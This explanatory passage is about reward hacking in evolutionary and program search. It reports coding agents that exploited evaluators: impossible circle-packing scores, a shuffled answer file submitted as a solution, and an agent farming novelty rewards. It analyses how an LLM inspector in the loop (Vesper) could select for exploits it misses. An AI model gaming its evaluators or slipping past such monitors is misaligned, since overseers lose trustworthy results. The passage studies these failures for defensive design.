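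### Several objectives

A designer with two objectives can also score them separately. The search then keeps each candidate unless another is better on one objective and at least as good on the other. The candidates it keeps form the Pareto front.

Suppose the hiker scores calories and water separately. The bag with all the food has 21,500 calories and no water, while the best bag with water has 15,000 calories. Neither beats the other on both scores, so the search keeps both. The exploit is still there, but so is the bag she wants, and she can choose between them at the end.

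The designer has to think of including water as an objective and then prevent the search from favouring the easier goal. The search did favour the easier goal when Kamath and colleagues scored their gopher traps on both lethality and coherence.

Adding objectives weakens selection. If 100 candidates have random, unrelated scores, about 5 will be on the Pareto front with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. With nearly half the population on the front, the search has little basis for choosing parents.

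### Rewarding novelty

Novelty search, introduced by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, removes the task score altogether. It rewards candidates for doing something new. The designer chooses how to describe a behaviour, such as by a robot's final position, and a common formula is

novelty = average distance to the k most similar behaviours seen so far.

Rewarding candidates for behaving in new ways helps when the task score leads the search into a dead end, because a candidate that fails in a new way can be a step towards one that succeeds. It also removes the reward for repeating an exploit. Once the record contains a tower that falls 2 metres to the right, another that lands in the same place scores almost nothing.

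But towers of different heights land in different places, so each could still count as new. The description of behaviour replaces the fitness function and carries the same risk of loopholes. The Pokémon agent that stayed near the moving flowers, for example, was earning a novelty reward. Dharna and colleagues doubt that a more meaningful description would fully solve this, because an agent might find new ways to trigger novelty in that description too.

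Quality-diversity methods such as MAP-Elites combine novelty with a task score. They sort solutions into cells by behaviour, so an exploit in one cell cannot displace a good solution in another. However, an exploit that distorts the measure of behaviour can fill many cells at once, as the ACES puzzles did when their comments caused the labelling model to mislabel them.

Designers can combine this approach with real-world tests. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) describes a search that rewards new ways of walking, compares each gait's performance only with that of similar gaits, and uses tests on the physical robot to favour gaits that the simulator models accurately. One run produces a collection of gaits instead of just one.

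### An inspector inside the loop

In program search, a language model can inspect every candidate during the run. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, put such an inspector inside the loop of a system called Vesper. By contrast, the critique agent that Bäuerle and colleagues describe checks only the set-up, before AlphaEvolve starts.

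Each round, Vesper picks an earlier program as the parent and gives a coding agent a separate copy of its files. The agent can edit the code, run tests and correct its mistakes. The evaluator scores the resulting program. A second agent then reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. If the second agent suspects an exploit, the program can't become a parent.

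Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles. They gave each run 40 million tokens and ran each setting twice. The inspector was always gpt-5.1-codex-mini, a small OpenAI model, even when the larger gpt-5.2-codex wrote the programs. Some agents could look up earlier attempts in a database.

| Model writing the programs | Inspector | Database | Candidates per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
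|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | Yes | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | Yes | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

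Without the inspector, the larger model produced programs with scores above 10^10, which is impossible for real circles. Ishibashi and colleagues removed every score above 3 before reporting the best result. A one-line limit on scores would have caught these particular exploits.

They claim that the inspector improved the larger model's results, but the best scores don't support this. Without the database, the best score was 2.63599 whether or not the inspector was used. With the database, the runs that used the inspector did slightly worse. Inspection also used tokens, so the larger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates. The exploits evidently didn't ruin the uninspected runs, though they might on another task.

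Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. That may be true, but they compared only two models on one task, and the agents could read the evaluation code, which makes exploits easier to find. The IBM audit of other search systems found no invalid winners in circle packing.

The paper gives no error rates for the inspector, so we don't know how many legitimate programs it rejected or how many exploits it missed. The paper's count of flagged programs is also inconsistent. For the same setting, the text reports 29 of 352 and the table reports 26 of 338.

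Gabor and colleagues do report error rates for similar judges. On the problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed none of the known exploits. GPT-3.5, a much older model, missed four. But only 12 of the 308 solutions were confirmed exploits, and the researchers only spot-checked solutions that no method had flagged, so some exploits may have gone undetected.

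Those solutions had also not gone through selection against the judge. In a search, selection could come to favour whatever the inspector misses. Suppose that 99 out of 100 exploits are obvious and one is subtle, and that the inspector catches 99% of obvious exploits but only 20% of subtle ones. On average, 0.99 obvious exploits and 0.8 subtle ones survive the first inspection. If their offspring inherit the same trick and face the same inspector, over 98% of the exploits that survive the second inspection will be subtle. The designer would see the inspector catching many obvious exploits and might conclude that it was working well.

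The inspector can still stop exploits from taking over if it catches enough of them. As with fragile exploits, even a fivefold advantage can't make up for losing more than 80% of copies each round. But it has to catch that share of every kind of exploit, and the overall detection rate doesn't show whether it does.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) uses a similar judge in reinforcement learning. Some of its smaller models had randomly shuffled a sample answer file and submitted it as their solution. A language model now checks the code before it runs, and a suspected exploit gets a reward of −0.5 without being run. This saves computing time but makes the judge part of the reward, so training favours code the judge accepts.

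Nobody has published a test of whether selection in Vesper favours exploits that the inspector misses. Researchers could have people examine random samples of accepted programs from early and late in a run. If selection does favour these exploits, they should make up a larger share of the late sample.

### A research agenda from 2019

In a 2019 paper, Lehman asks how evolutionary search could become safe enough for routine use outside the laboratory. He takes five problems from an earlier AI safety paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues and applies them to an evolved robot that cleans an office. The robot might break a vase while crossing the room, make messes to clean up, or hide dirt under a rug because its supervisor only glances at the floor. It might also damage something while still learning, or behave badly in an unfamiliar situation.

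Lehman argues that researchers in his field rarely see some of these problems because they design simulations where the problems can't arise. A typical simulated world contains only some walls and whatever the task requires, so there is nothing else to break. He proposes harder benchmarks, such as mazes with deep holes or fragile objects, and testing the finished controller in separate environments.

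He also recommends letting people guide the search by choosing which candidates become parents, demonstrating good behaviour or stopping dangerous actions. People get tired of this, so a surrogate model may have to replace them, with regular checks against their actual judgments.

His most distinctive proposal is to use evolution to find failures in other systems. Earlier researchers had already used novelty search to look for unexpected behaviour in a robot's navigation system and a car's door locks. Rainbow Teaming later looked for weaknesses in language models in much the same way.

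Other later work has taken up parts of the agenda, but mostly for language models rather than robots. EvilGenie, for example, is a reward hacking benchmark for coding agents. Lehman also co-wrote the 2026 collection of anecdotes, which advises designers to test new objectives repeatedly and says that these "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation".

### Checking one fitness function

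Suppose a grower wants to evolve a program that keeps her tomato plants warm in winter without wasting electricity. The program controls a 5 kW heater and four vents, one in each corner of the greenhouse. A simulator models a day when it is 0°C outside. Her fitness function is

score = number of hourly readings between 18°C and 22°C − 0.1 × kilowatt-hours used.

The simulated thermometer is in one corner. Before running the search, the designer writes down her assumption that all the plants must stay warm all the time. The formula includes neither "all the plants" nor "all the time".

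Next, she works out the highest score a program can legitimately get. The greenhouse loses 0.125 kW for each degree it is warmer than the air outside, so keeping it at 18°C for 24 hours takes 0.125 × 18 × 24 = 54 kilowatt-hours. The limit is therefore 24 − 5.4 = 18.6, and any higher score must be due to an error.

She then scores some simple programs by hand, including ones that try to cheat.

| Program | Electricity | Original score | Revised score |
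|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole greenhouse at 18°C | 54 kWh | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Heats only for the ten minutes before each reading | 20 kWh | 22.0 | 6.9 |
| Heats only the corner with the thermometer | 6 kWh | 23.4 | −0.6 |
| Leaves the heater off | 0 kWh | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the heater on full | 120 kWh | −12.0 | −12.0 |

Under the original score, two programs that would kill the plants beat the one that works as intended. She has the simulator record the temperature in all four corners every minute. She first considers counting only the minutes when every corner is between 18°C and 22°C. But a program that keeps the greenhouse at 15°C would then score −4.5, which is lower than the score of a program that leaves the heater off. Early selection would probably favour programs that do nothing.

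She gives partial credit instead. Each minute scores the coldest corner's temperature divided by 18, up to 1, or zero if any corner is above 22°C. The revised score is 24 times the average of these, minus the same charge for electricity. The program that heats the room as intended now scores highest, and one that heats it partway scores higher than one that does nothing.

The electricity charge needs checking too. Warming the greenhouse by one degree for an hour earns 1/18 of a point, or about 0.056, and loses 0.0125 to the charge. If she charged 0.5 points per kilowatt-hour instead of 0.1, the loss would be 0.0625, and the best strategy would be to leave the heater off.

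She also rejects any program that crashes or returns an incomplete set of readings, so that missing data can't count as good weather. She runs each program on many recorded winter days, because a program scored on only one day could follow a fixed timetable, and she keeps ten other days for testing the winner. The maximum score possible without cheating varies by day, so she recalculates it from each day's weather.

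The revised score still leaves out things she may care about. A program could switch the heater on and off every minute and wear it out, or keep the air so damp that the plants rot. She can limit the switching now, but the simulator doesn't model humidity. Before trusting the winning program with her tomatoes, she can run it for a week in the real greenhouse with a few spare plants, and check the plants as well as the thermometers.
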